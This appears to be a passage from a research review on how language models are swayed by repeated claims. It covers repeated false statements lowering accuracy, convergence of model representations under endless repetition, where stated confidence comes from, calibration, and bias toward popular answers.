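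Prior knowledge limits the effect of repeated reports. When the false claims contradicted facts that models typically know, phi4 accepted 7% of them without any report and 24% after three copies of a report. Metales and colleagues do not give a figure for a single report on these claims, so one report might have produced the same rise. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) likewise found across twelve models that a suggested answer is more persuasive if the model already gave it some probability.

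Removing copies before the model sees them avoids relying on the model's judgment. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues kept only one report from each group of copies they detected, which cut acceptance of copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points. Their text-matching detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but missed all 600 articles that language models had reworded.

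### Models that reason, and models told where reports come from

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model in the news experiment whose reasoning could not be turned off, did best when given information about the reports' origins. With a note that the copies shared a source, it rejected or declined to judge every claim. A table listing each report's original source, with no instruction about how to use it, had almost the same effect. Without this information, its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. But reasoning did not stop repetition from affecting it. When it could also answer "Unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies.

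Naphade found that asking models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a percentage point. But he asked for the reasoning only after the model had answered, so it may have been mainly a justification of that answer.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested newer models on invented scenarios that described where each report came from. They first repeated a report, then had another speaker pass it on, and then based the two speakers' reports on separate observations instead of a shared one. The table shows how many percentage points each step moved the models' choices, with the sign giving the direction.

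| Model | Report repeated | Another speaker relays it | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |

Separate observations mattered most in all four models, as they should. Repeating a report moved choices by 7 points or less in nine of the eleven models with usable results. The exceptions, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, moved in opposite directions. Qwen3.5-27B ran without step-by-step reasoning, so reasoning cannot fully explain why these results differ from those of Schuster and colleagues. Stating the origin of each report probably helped, and the repeated reports may also have been less prominent than a second full table.

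The best results come from Shao and colleagues, who gave each model all the numbers it needed: how reliable the reports were, which ones shared an origin and how strongly their errors were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, both using a low level of reasoning, came within 0.1 percentage points of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Three models that answered without a reasoning mode did much worse when the three reports from a source always agreed and should have counted as one. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B 5.5. When the researchers replaced the exact figures for dependence with a verbal description, Opus 5.5 came within 0.1 points of the probability implied by the full figures in only 319 of 998 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Both still gave less weight to reports that were more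 closely related.

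## Repeating a wrong answer, once and a thousand times

In most of the experiments on competing sources, the models could not have learned in training which claim was true. When a model has learned the right answer, a false statement in its context competes with what it learned. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, repeated false statements up to ten times and measured the models' answers and uncertainty. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, repeated a suggested answer up to 1,000 times and worked out what should happen as the number of copies grows without limit.

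### Ten copies of a false statement

Fastowski and Kasneci gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. For each model they kept only the questions it answered correctly, from 79% of them for GPT-4o to 43% for LLaMA. They then asked those questions again with a false statement in front, such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey" before a question about who directed the film. The prompts gave no source for the statement, which appeared once, twice, five or ten times. Other prompts began with a single unrelated statement, such as one about the development of video recorders.

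The table shows the percentage of questions that the models still answered correctly, averaged over ten runs. The first row is below 100% for three models because they did not always repeat their original answer.

| Text before the question | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 82.9% |
| Unrelated statement | 95.8% | 91.4% | 86.6% | 73.4% |
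| False statement, once | 92.1% | 78.1% | 51.6% | 35.9% |
| Twice | 75.9% | 64.2% | 35.2% | 23.1% |
| Five times | 71.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 18.2% |
| Ten times | 68.7% | 57.8% | 26.5% | 15.8% |

The second copy of the wrong answer added no evidence, but it lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points in all four models. In GPT-4o, it lowered accuracy more than the first copy did. The last five copies together lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. Some of the first copy's effect came from simply adding a sentence to the prompt, since even an unrelated sentence lowered Mistral's accuracy by 13 points.

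The models may also have treated the task as a reading exercise, in which the right answer is the one in the text. Fastowski and Kasneci partly tested this with a second instruction that asked for the "true and exact" answer. After ten copies, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 68.7% to 81.0%, but LLaMA's only from 15.8% to 17.7%. Misunderstanding the task could explain part of GPT-4o's errors but few of LLaMA's, unless LLaMA ignored the instruction.

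### Uncertainty about wrong answers

Fastowski and Kasneci measured uncertainty in three ways: the entropy of the ten most likely tokens at each position in the answer, the answer's perplexity, and the average probability of its tokens. All three are forms of token confidence. They averaged the results separately for right and wrong answers.

When a single false statement led to a wrong answer, uncertainty rose by up to 56.6%. With more copies of the statement, uncertainty about wrong answers fell in all four models and could end up 52.8% below its level on prompts with no false statement.

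The two percentages probably have different baselines, though. Even without a false statement, the models were less certain of their wrong answers than of their right ones, and their wrong answers had lower entropy after one false statement than after none. The 56.6% rise therefore probably compares wrong answers with right ones, while the 52.8% fall probably compares wrong answers with other wrong answers. Combining them into one sequence, from 100 up to 157 and then down to 47, would be a mistake.

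Falling uncertainty about wrong answers is worrying because people use uncertainty to catch errors. Suppose a help service withholds any answer with a token confidence below 80%. After one false statement, Mistral gets about 48 of 100 questions wrong. If its confidence in those answers is 70%, the service withholds them all. After ten copies of the statement, Mistral gets about 74 wrong. If its confidence in those answers has risen to 90%, the service shows them all. The confidence figures are invented, but the error counts come from the table. Fastowski and Kasneci conclude that uncertainty is not a suitable way to detect this kind of manipulation.

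The models' confidence in their right answers barely changed. The average token probability of right answers stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 whether the prompt contained no extra statement, a false one or an unrelated one.

The averages for wrong answers cover different questions at each number of copies. Mistral's wrong answers after ten copies include many to questions it still answered correctly after one copy, so the fall in average uncertainty does not show how much confidence rose on any single question. Researchers could measure that by tracking the probability of "Hitchcock" on the same question from one copy to ten.

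The fall could also happen because induction heads copy the false answer from the prompt. To rule that out, researchers need a second measure of confidence that does not depend on how easily the model produces the answer.

### Newer tests of confidence

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured confidence in several ways in the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B answered each of 200 TriviaQA questions, received one follow-up message from the user, and answered again. About 60% of the first answers were right. Tran calculated token confidence from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Tran also asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The table shows how both measures changed from the first answer to the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

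| User's follow-up | Accuracy of second answer | Change in token confidence | Change in probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 57.0% | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Agrees and asks it to answer again | 56.5% | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 44.5% | +0.02 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 84.5% | +0.09 | 0.00 |

In the first row, nobody makes a claim, so the only new text that bears on the answer is the model's own first answer, which is now in its context and easy to repeat. Token confidence rose, but accuracy and the probability of "true" hardly changed. This is close to a direct test of whether greater ease makes an answer seem truer, and in this model greater ease did not have that effect. In the four other models Tran checked, asking again also changed the probability of "true" by no more than 0.03, and token confidence rose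 in three of them.

The third row makes the copying explanation more plausible. Thirty answers changed from right to wrong after the user supplied a wrong one, and the probability of "true" on these fell by an average of 0.85. The model gave the wrong answer but mostly judged it false when asked. Repeating the wrong answer ten times might have produced a different result, but Tran's users stated it only once.

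The wording of the objection also mattered less than the answer it contained. Stating a wrong answer, without telling the model it was mistaken, turned 77 right answers wrong. An objection with no alternative answer turned 71 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, so it led the model to change answers without steering it towards a particular one.

Token confidence can mislead after a single persuasive message too. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such messages raised the expected calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B's token confidence from 6% to 26% on TriviaQA, and by 14 and 11 points on two other question sets. On average, in 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, a right answer had become wrong. Calibration error on TriviaQA also rose, from 23% to 32%, when confidence was measured by asking the model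 whether its answer was true. Tran found almost no change in the same measure in Qwen2.5-7B, so it is not a dependable safeguard.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, a 2026 comparison of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, is the closest recent work to a test of repetition. The models became more confident in wrong answers as misleading text made up more of what they retrieved. But a larger share of misleading text can also contain more arguments and apparent sources, so the result may not show an effect of repetition itself.

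A single wrong suggestion can also raise a model's reported confidence. In an exploratory analysis in *The Civilization Framework* (2026), models with limited means of checking claims reported an average confidence of 45.5 out of 100 and were right 32.5% of the time. When they saw a wrong answer first, their confidence rose to 69.2, but their accuracy rose only to 34.0%.

Another experiment included repetition but did not measure confidence. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressured eight open models with up to four messages: a contradiction, a confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority. Depending on the model, 52% to 96% of correct answers changed to the suggested false one. Because the messages built on each other, the result does not show how much of the change came from repetition.

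Dutta and colleagues also tested whether models could recover the right answer. In 46 cases where Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a false answer, they asked the question again and told the model to disregard earlier claims. It answered correctly in 16 cases with the whole conversation in its context, but in 42 when the context held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The other models they tested this way showed no clear difference. So, at least in Llama, the pressure had mostly made the right answer harder to reach from that context. Fastowski and Kasneci call the effect of false statements "knowledge drift", but they too point out that a prompt does not change what the model has stored.

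### From ten copies to any number

Hu and colleagues studied single prompts that each contained a question, N identical copies of a sentence asserting an answer, and a cue such as "Answer:". One prompt asked how many months a US senator had served, then repeated that "Five" is true. The prompts included no argument, named source or conversation, so only the number of copies changed.

At each position in a text, every layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. The model calculates its probabilities for the next token from the final layer's representation at the last position. Let E(N) be that representation after N copies. The main theorem states that E(N) approaches a fixed limit as N grows:

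E(N) → E(∞) as N → ∞

The same is true of the representations in every earlier layer. Because the next-token probabilities depend on E(N), they settle too.

The proof assumes that the model runs without randomness and that each position can use only the text before it. The model must get all its information about word order from rotary position embedding, a common method that makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Its representations must stay within a fixed size, and a small change in a layer's input must produce only a proportionately small change in its output. The proof also assumes an infinite context window, which no real model has.

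The proof begins with the first layer, where the copies of the sentence differ only in their distance from the answer cue. As that distance grows, the attention score of each token in the sentence varies as a combination of regular waves, which average out to a fixed value over enough copies. The question has a fixed number of tokens, so its share of attention shrinks towards zero as copies are added. The attention output therefore approaches a fixed average of the repeated sentence.

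The first layer's outputs for the later copies are also almost identical, so the second layer receives nearly the same kind of repeating input and the argument applies again. Hu and colleagues repeat it for every remaining layer.

### Whether endless repetition changes the answer

To find out which answer the model ends up favouring, Hu and colleagues compare the scores from which it calculates its token probabilities. Let a be the repeated answer and b the answer the model gave without repetition. The answer shift after N copies is:

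g(N) = score of a − score of b

The odds of a against b are exp(g). If g is 2, the repeated answer a is about 7.4 times as probable as the original answer b, and if g is −1, it is about 0.37 times as probable. Since E(N) has a limit, g(N) has one too. If that limit is positive, enough copies will make a more probable than b. If it is negative, b will be more probable once there are enough copies, although a might briefly be more probable with fewer.

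A toy calculation shows how repetition can take over a model's attention without always changing its answer. Suppose a model has one attention step, in which the question has weight 8 and each copy has weight 1. The copies' share of attention is N ÷ (N + 8). The question contributes −2 to the answer shift, favouring the original answer, and the copies contribute +1. Attention averages these contributions according to their weights:

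attention output = (8 × (−2) + N × 1) ÷ (8 + N)

The rest of the network then adds a fixed amount, which is −0.5 for one question and −1.5 for another.

| Copies | Copies' share of attention | Answer shift, first question | Answer shift, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −2.50 | −3.50 |
| 1 | 11% | −2.17 | −3.17 |
| 8 | 50% | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 100 | 93% | +0.28 | −0.72 |
| 1,000 | 99% | +0.48 | −0.52 |
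| No limit | 100% | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The first answer flips after 40 copies and the second never does, even though the copies receive 99% of the attention in both cases by N = 1,000. Each new copy takes attention from the question, but the average contribution of the copies stays at +1, so adding more has almost no effect once they receive nearly all the attention.

The proof implies that if the question's share of attention falls to zero in every layer, the final representation depends only on the repeated sentence and the answer cue. This fits poorly with Hu and colleagues' description of the limits as "query-dependent", meaning that they differ from question to question. The question can still matter indirectly, because it determines which answer the sentence asserts and which original answer the researchers compare it with.

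Real prompts may be far from that extreme. Attention weights grow exponentially with scores, so a token whose score is 7 higher has about 1,100 times the weight. If the question in the toy calculation had weight 1,000 instead of 8, 1,000 copies would receive only half the attention. Answers can therefore depend directly on the question even in the longest prompts researchers can test.

### Tests on six models

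Hu and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: two Falcon3 models, Mistral-7B, Apollo-1-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The three main question sets contained 1,769 multiple-choice questions and 561 open ones. Some answers flipped almost at once, some flipped only after many copies, and some never changed.

The models' internal calculations had mostly stopped changing by 1,000 copies. The share of layers that had stopped changing was 87% to 100% by a loose criterion and 34% to 95% by one ten times stricter, depending on the model, the question set and the part of the layer. The next-token probabilities also levelled off as copies were added.

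Hu and colleagues then used their averaging method to estimate the answer shift and predict whether each answer would flip. The table shows how often the predictions were right after 1,000 copies.

| Possible change | Average across models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer to another | 86.1% | 71.8–90.7% |
| Wrong answer to right answer | 82.2% | 74.6–98.8% |
| Right answer to wrong answer | 80.0% | 71.2–85.9% |

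The averages after 500 and 750 copies were also between about 80% and 86%. To predict the answer after 1,000 copies, however, the method uses the model's internal representations from a run with 1,000 copies, and that run already produces the answer. The tests therefore measure how well averaging over the copies describes what the model does. They do not show that anyone could tell beforehand whether repetition would change the answer to a question.

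The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because one outcome seems to have been much more common than the other. Hu and colleagues report a second measure, the F1 score, which counts correct predictions of only one outcome, presumably a flip:

F1 = 2 × correct flip predictions ÷ (2 × correct flip predictions + errors)

For Mistral's changes from one wrong answer to another, accuracy was 88.7% and F1 was 94.0%. These figures imply that the method correctly predicted a flip in about 88.5% of cases and was wrong in 11.3%, which leaves almost no cases in which it correctly predicted that an answer would stay the same. Predicting a flip every time would have done about as well. At 1,000 copies, the same calculation gives a similar result, to within about six percentage points, for every model except Qwen2.5-1.5B.

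The size of the shifts provides better support. On the multiple-choice questions, the estimated answer shifts closely matched the ones the models actually produced, which simply guessing "flip" could not have achieved.

### What "not accumulating evidence" means

Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions do not accumulate as evidence. If they did, each copy would multiply the odds of the repeated answer by the same factor. With a factor of 1.2, a thousand copies would multiply the odds by about 10^79. In the toy calculation, the odds for the first question never rise above exp(0.5), or 1.65 to 1.

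The effect of repetition can have a ceiling and still be far too large. In the toy model, the odds start at 0.08 to 1 and approach 1.65 to 1, so repetition multiplies them by about 20. A model that counted each source once would respond only to the first copy, which multiplies the toy model's odds by just 1.4. The rest of the increase comes from later copies, which add no evidence.

A ceiling on the effect of repetition also does not show that a model can tell repetition from real evidence. The proof assumes that representations stay within a fixed size, which by itself limits how far any text can move the answer, even testimony from a thousand independent witnesses. Showing that a model treats repetition and independent evidence differently requires comparing them directly. Schuster and colleagues did this by comparing one user's repeated table with two users' separate tables. Hu and colleagues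 did not make this comparison, because they varied only the number of identical copies.

Their experiment also measures which answer a model prefers, not which answer it judges to be true. The repeated sentence contains the answer the model has to produce, so copying could account for many of the flips. The two Falcon3 models are base models, trained to continue text but not further trained as chat assistants, so they may give the repeated answer simply because it is the most likely continuation.

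The levelling-off resembles the human results, although Hassan and Barber described their curve as logarithmic, and a logarithm keeps rising without limit. Their data fit a ceiling too. A curve of the toy calculation's form, with the weight of 8 reduced to 1, is:

truth rating = 3.64 + 1.24 × N ÷ (N + 1)

The curve comes within 0.1 points of the average ratings in the second experiment for 1, 9, 18 and 27 exposures. Many other curves would also fit these four data points.

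Similar curves can have different causes. The human effect persisted over a week's delay, whereas every copy in a prompt is still there when the model answers. If a model's answer changes only after the fortieth copy, ease of processing is also an unlikely explanation, because the repeated sentence is already almost perfectly predictable after one copy. The growing share of attention on the copies is a more likely cause.

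## Where a model's stated confidence comes from

Repeating an answer in a prompt makes it easier for a model to produce, which raises token confidence almost automatically. Stated confidence should rise too if models base it on how easily the answer came. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* by altering the internal activity of three open models and measuring how stated confidence changed. They asked when a model computes its confidence and what that confidence is based on.

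### When the model works it out

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, or it might compute it while answering and store the result. To find out which, Kumaran and colleagues showed Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the answer it had given earlier, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. The ten possible ratings ran from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

At the line break, the model has not yet reached the request for a rating, so any confidence signal there cannot be a response to it. (The opening line did say that the answer was the model's own, which might have invited some checking.)

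The researchers first used steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's internal activity. They averaged the activity for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern reflected confidence and not accuracy. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. These effects were strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, where Gemma produces its rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token right after the line break had no effect.

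Kumaran and colleagues next used patching, in which researchers disrupt a model's computation and then restore one part of it. They replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activity at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, even though the answer was still missing, but restoring it at the next token recovered none.

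To test whether the line break carries information about confidence or only stores the answer for the model to judge later, the researchers copied the line-break activity from one question into another. Activity from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and copying in the other direction raised the low-confidence question's rating. Both changes were larger than those caused by copying activity between questions with similar ratings, so the line break must carry information about confidence itself.

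Finally, they traced the signal's route by blocking attention between some token positions, using a shorter prompt with a 0-to-9 rating scale.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control | – |
| Final colon reading the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

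The signal therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon. In the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the signal could still reach the colon through the hundred or more instruction tokens in between.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, patching and swapping worked at the line break too, but erasing the activity there did not disrupt the ratings. Its written reasoning also carried information about its confidence, so the model may have had other copies of the signal to use.

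### How much token probabilities explain

Token probabilities explain only a small part of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, although they should predict it well if stated confidence were a readout of ease. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together, the six summaries explained 10.0% of the variation. Adding the activity at the line break explained a further 38%. A differently tuned regression on that activity explained about 75%, so the exact share that the activity explains is uncertain.

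If ease of production explains 10% of the variance in stated confidence, the correlation between them is 0.32, so an answer one standard deviation easier to produce than average would get about a third of a standard deviation more stated confidence. Ease may not cause the confidence, because a model that knows an answer should both produce it easily and be confident in it. Altering the model's activity just before the answer, at the position that determines its first token, did not change stated confidence.

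They conclude that stated confidence reflects a "richer evaluation" of how well an answer fits the question, but it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 71% of the time, compared with about 75% for average token probability. The extra 38% covers anything at the line break that predicts the rating, including features unrelated to whether the answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced the components that inflate stated confidence and found that they respond to the answer a model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

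### Whether familiarity could still matter

Kumaran and colleagues did not test spillover, because they did not vary what the model had seen earlier. The richer signal they describe could itself include familiarity. People can feel that they know an answer because the terms of the question are familiar, and a model might be more confident about a well-known name for a similar reason. The probabilities of the answer's tokens might not reflect this familiarity, which would then count towards the extra 38%. The experiments are evidence against the narrower idea that the model simply reports how easily it produced the answer.

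A direct test would keep the answer fixed and measure the signal at the line break with and without the magpie quiz before the question. If the signal were higher with the quiz, familiarity would be affecting confidence before anyone asked for a rating.

Tran comes closer to varying ease. Tran reports that in 172 of 200 conversations, Qwen2.5-7B's token confidence rose after one kind of follow-up message but its stated confidence did not. In 51 of those 172, stated confidence fell. The pattern depends on the model, since stated confidence moved the other way in Microsoft's Phi-4.

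Other evidence suggests that familiar wording raises stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026, *Same Answer, Different Confidence*) gave five open models two correct forms of the same trivia answer, such as a person's usual name and an alias. Stated confidence was 11.4 percentage points higher for the standard form. That form matched the model's own wording in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alias. A fluency account predicts this result, since only the wording changed. But an unusual alias may also look like a mistake, and Kim and Kang did not test whether confidence rose most where surprisal fell most.

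The models were much less sensitive to whether an answer was right. They gave the standard correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, although this comparison used a different set of questions. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one. The model wasn't told which answer was its own, so its confidence may have come from its existing beliefs or from familiar wording.

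### Unrelated text can raise confidence

Unrelated earlier text can also change a model's stated confidence. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, took Qwen3-32B's partial solutions to maths problems and cut off the last 64 tokens. They then asked the model how confident it was, using the ten classes from Kumaran and colleagues. They kept the partial solution the same but varied what came before the problem: nothing, an extract from Shakespeare's plays, or an earlier exchange about a different problem. The table shows how often the model chose the highest class, "Almost certain".

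| Where the model wrote the solution | No extra text | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Earlier exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no extra text | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After an earlier exchange | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

In every row, the same solutions received the highest rating more often with any of the extra texts than with none. The plays are no evidence about a maths problem, so this is spillover. They also did not contain the answer, so the effect is not evidence of familiarity with it.

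The change in confidence is also smaller than it looks in the table. Qwen3-32B usually chose between the top two classes, which cover probabilities of 80–90% and 90–100%. If it always chose one of these, and each is counted at its midpoint, the rise in the top class's share from 62.0% to 90.4% would raise average confidence only from about 91% to 94%. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model mostly chose 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, a change of less than a tenth of a point in the average answer.

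Rodionov and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to judge its confidence may be less reliable in unusual contexts. Extra text may instead make the model more inclined to finish its reasoning. When they let it continue the same partial solutions for 64 tokens, it finished reasoning in 46% of cases after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, against 21% without the added text. It also wrote "But" less often (20% against 46%). Higher confidence could have made it stop checking, or a tendency to finish could have both raised its confidence and reduced its checking. The researchers did not examine the model's internal activity, so they cannot tell which. They also did not compare confidence with accuracy, so the higher ratings may not have been worse calibrated.

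An experiment on whether repeating a claim raises a model's confidence needs a control with unrelated text of the same length. Without one, a rise in confidence after five copies of the claim might come from the longer prompt.

Long conversations may weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models' memory for where items came from and collected 72,000 confidence ratings. When the models judged one item at a time, accuracy predicted confidence. After a longer conversation, accuracy no longer predicted confidence, which depended mainly on which model was answering.

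### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Models are often overconfident even without repetition. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, using analyses planned in advance. The models reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

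The models' overconfidence depended strongly on difficulty, which the average doesn't show. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models then stated how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the actual probability from US life tables.

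For the 1-year range, the models reported 34.2% confidence when the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they reported 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the actual probability, but not by enough. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect, and any noisy measure of confidence can produce it, even without misattributed ease.

On this task, reasoning models' confidence was much closer to their chance of being right. Their confidence averaged 53.5% and their chance of being right averaged 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models.

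Newer models still vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Those answers had an average confidence of 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the relevant evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when other text buried it. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than every other model, including those from the earlier 2.5 generation.

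A model can also rank its chances fairly well before it has an answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry and estimate its chance of settling each one. They excluded 13 and asked it to try the other 87. In about 71% of pairs of one success and one failure, the model had given the success the higher estimate. It made these estimates before attempting any solution, so they could not reflect how easily it wrote one.

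### How the measurement changes the result

The prompt can affect whether token confidence or stated confidence looks better. Kim and Kang kept each generated answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token confidence after different prompts. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the original prompt, which also asked for a probability.

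The prompt also changed how well token confidence ranked answers. Token confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. Stated confidence was higher for the right answer 70% of the time, so it looked better than token confidence after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt, and moving the word "Answer:" changed little.

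Kumaran and colleagues read token probabilities from the run in which Gemma produced its answer, the setting where Kim and Kang found token confidence most informative. The weak link between token confidence and stated confidence is therefore unlikely to come from measuring token confidence after the wrong prompt.

Michael and colleagues point out that step-by-step reasoning also biases token probabilities. If a model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", it will give the letter C a high probability because its own text has already named it. A comparison of token confidence before and after repetition could then show little change because the reasoning had already pushed confidence close to 100%.

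Stated confidence also depends on how the question is asked. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a number. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could shift confidence enough to change which answers passed a threshold.

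According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a simple percentage. Repetition can hardly raise confidence that is already near its maximum, so a null result from such a model would be weak evidence against spillover.

### Confidence affects whether a model answers

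A rise in confidence matters more if it changes what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option to abstain. Models abstained more on questions where their token confidence had been low the first time. Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after accounting for token confidence, although it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

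The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. At the strongest low-confidence setting, it abstained on 66.5% of questions and answered 59.2% of the rest correctly. At the strongest high-confidence setting, it abstained on 7.0% and answered 53.7% of the rest correctly. Out of 100 questions, it would give about 14 wrong answers at the low setting and 43 at the high one. If familiar wording raised the same internal signal, a model could answer questions it would otherwise decline, even if its preferred answer never changed.

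## Well-known names and falsehoods repeated in training

Familiarity can also come from training. Famous names appear in training text far more often than obscure ones, which could make a model favour them or put too much confidence in them. Researchers rarely have access to the training text, so they use Wikipedia to estimate how familiar a name is. But a model may be more confident about famous people because it has learned more about them, rather than because their names are familiar.

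### Famous wrong answers

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether models choose answers because they are well known. They took 12,210 questions from four existing collections and had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers for each, ranging from famous to obscure. They scored each option by its Wikipedia page views relative to the most viewed option in the same question. In one question, the right answer, Marie de' Medici, scored 0.36, and a wrong one, Marguerite of Valois, scored 1. Popular names were also easier for the models to produce, as the scores had an average correlation of 0.70 with the probability that models gave to the names themselves.

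Each question kept the same right answer, but its three wrong options were random, all more popular than the right answer (the "popular trap"), or all less popular. The researchers tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter.

The main result comes from the trap version of 874 questions from the MuSiQue collection. Accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.03 as the popularity of the chosen name rose, while confidence stayed at about 0.54 to 0.59. A more detailed breakdown gives slightly different figures.

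| Popularity of the chosen option | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 57.2% | 56.5% |
| Above 0.7 | 52.4% | 3.5% |

The way the questions were built could produce nearly all of this fall. In the trap version, the most popular option is always wrong. Suppose a model guesses at random on 1,000 such questions, and about 4% of the right answers score above 0.7, as in MuSiQue. It picks the most popular option about 250 times and is wrong every time. It picks a right answer that scores above 0.7 about 10 times. Its accuracy on options above 0.7 is at most 10 out of 260, or about 4%, even though popularity had no influence on its guesses. Also, if familiar names made the models surer, their confidence should have risen with popularity, but it did not.

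Comparing the versions avoids this problem, because the question and the right answer stay the same. Averaged over models and collections, accuracy was 42.5% with random wrong answers, 43.8% with more popular ones and 43.3% with less popular ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous names with little connection to the question are easy to rule out. They also point out that when the wrong answers were less popular, models correctly answered about 29% of the questions they missed in the trap version. That is about 16% of all questions, but because overall accuracy hardly differed, models must have got about 17% right in the trap version and wrong in the less popular one. The comparison may understate the effect of popularity, because the researchers reused the random wrong answers when they could not find three that were less popular than the right answer.

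Some larger models did favour famous names. On MuSiQue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65.1% of the time with random wrong answers, 58.7% with more popular ones and 67.3% with less popular ones. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. GPT-4o rated the popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible, which could explain a little of the difference.

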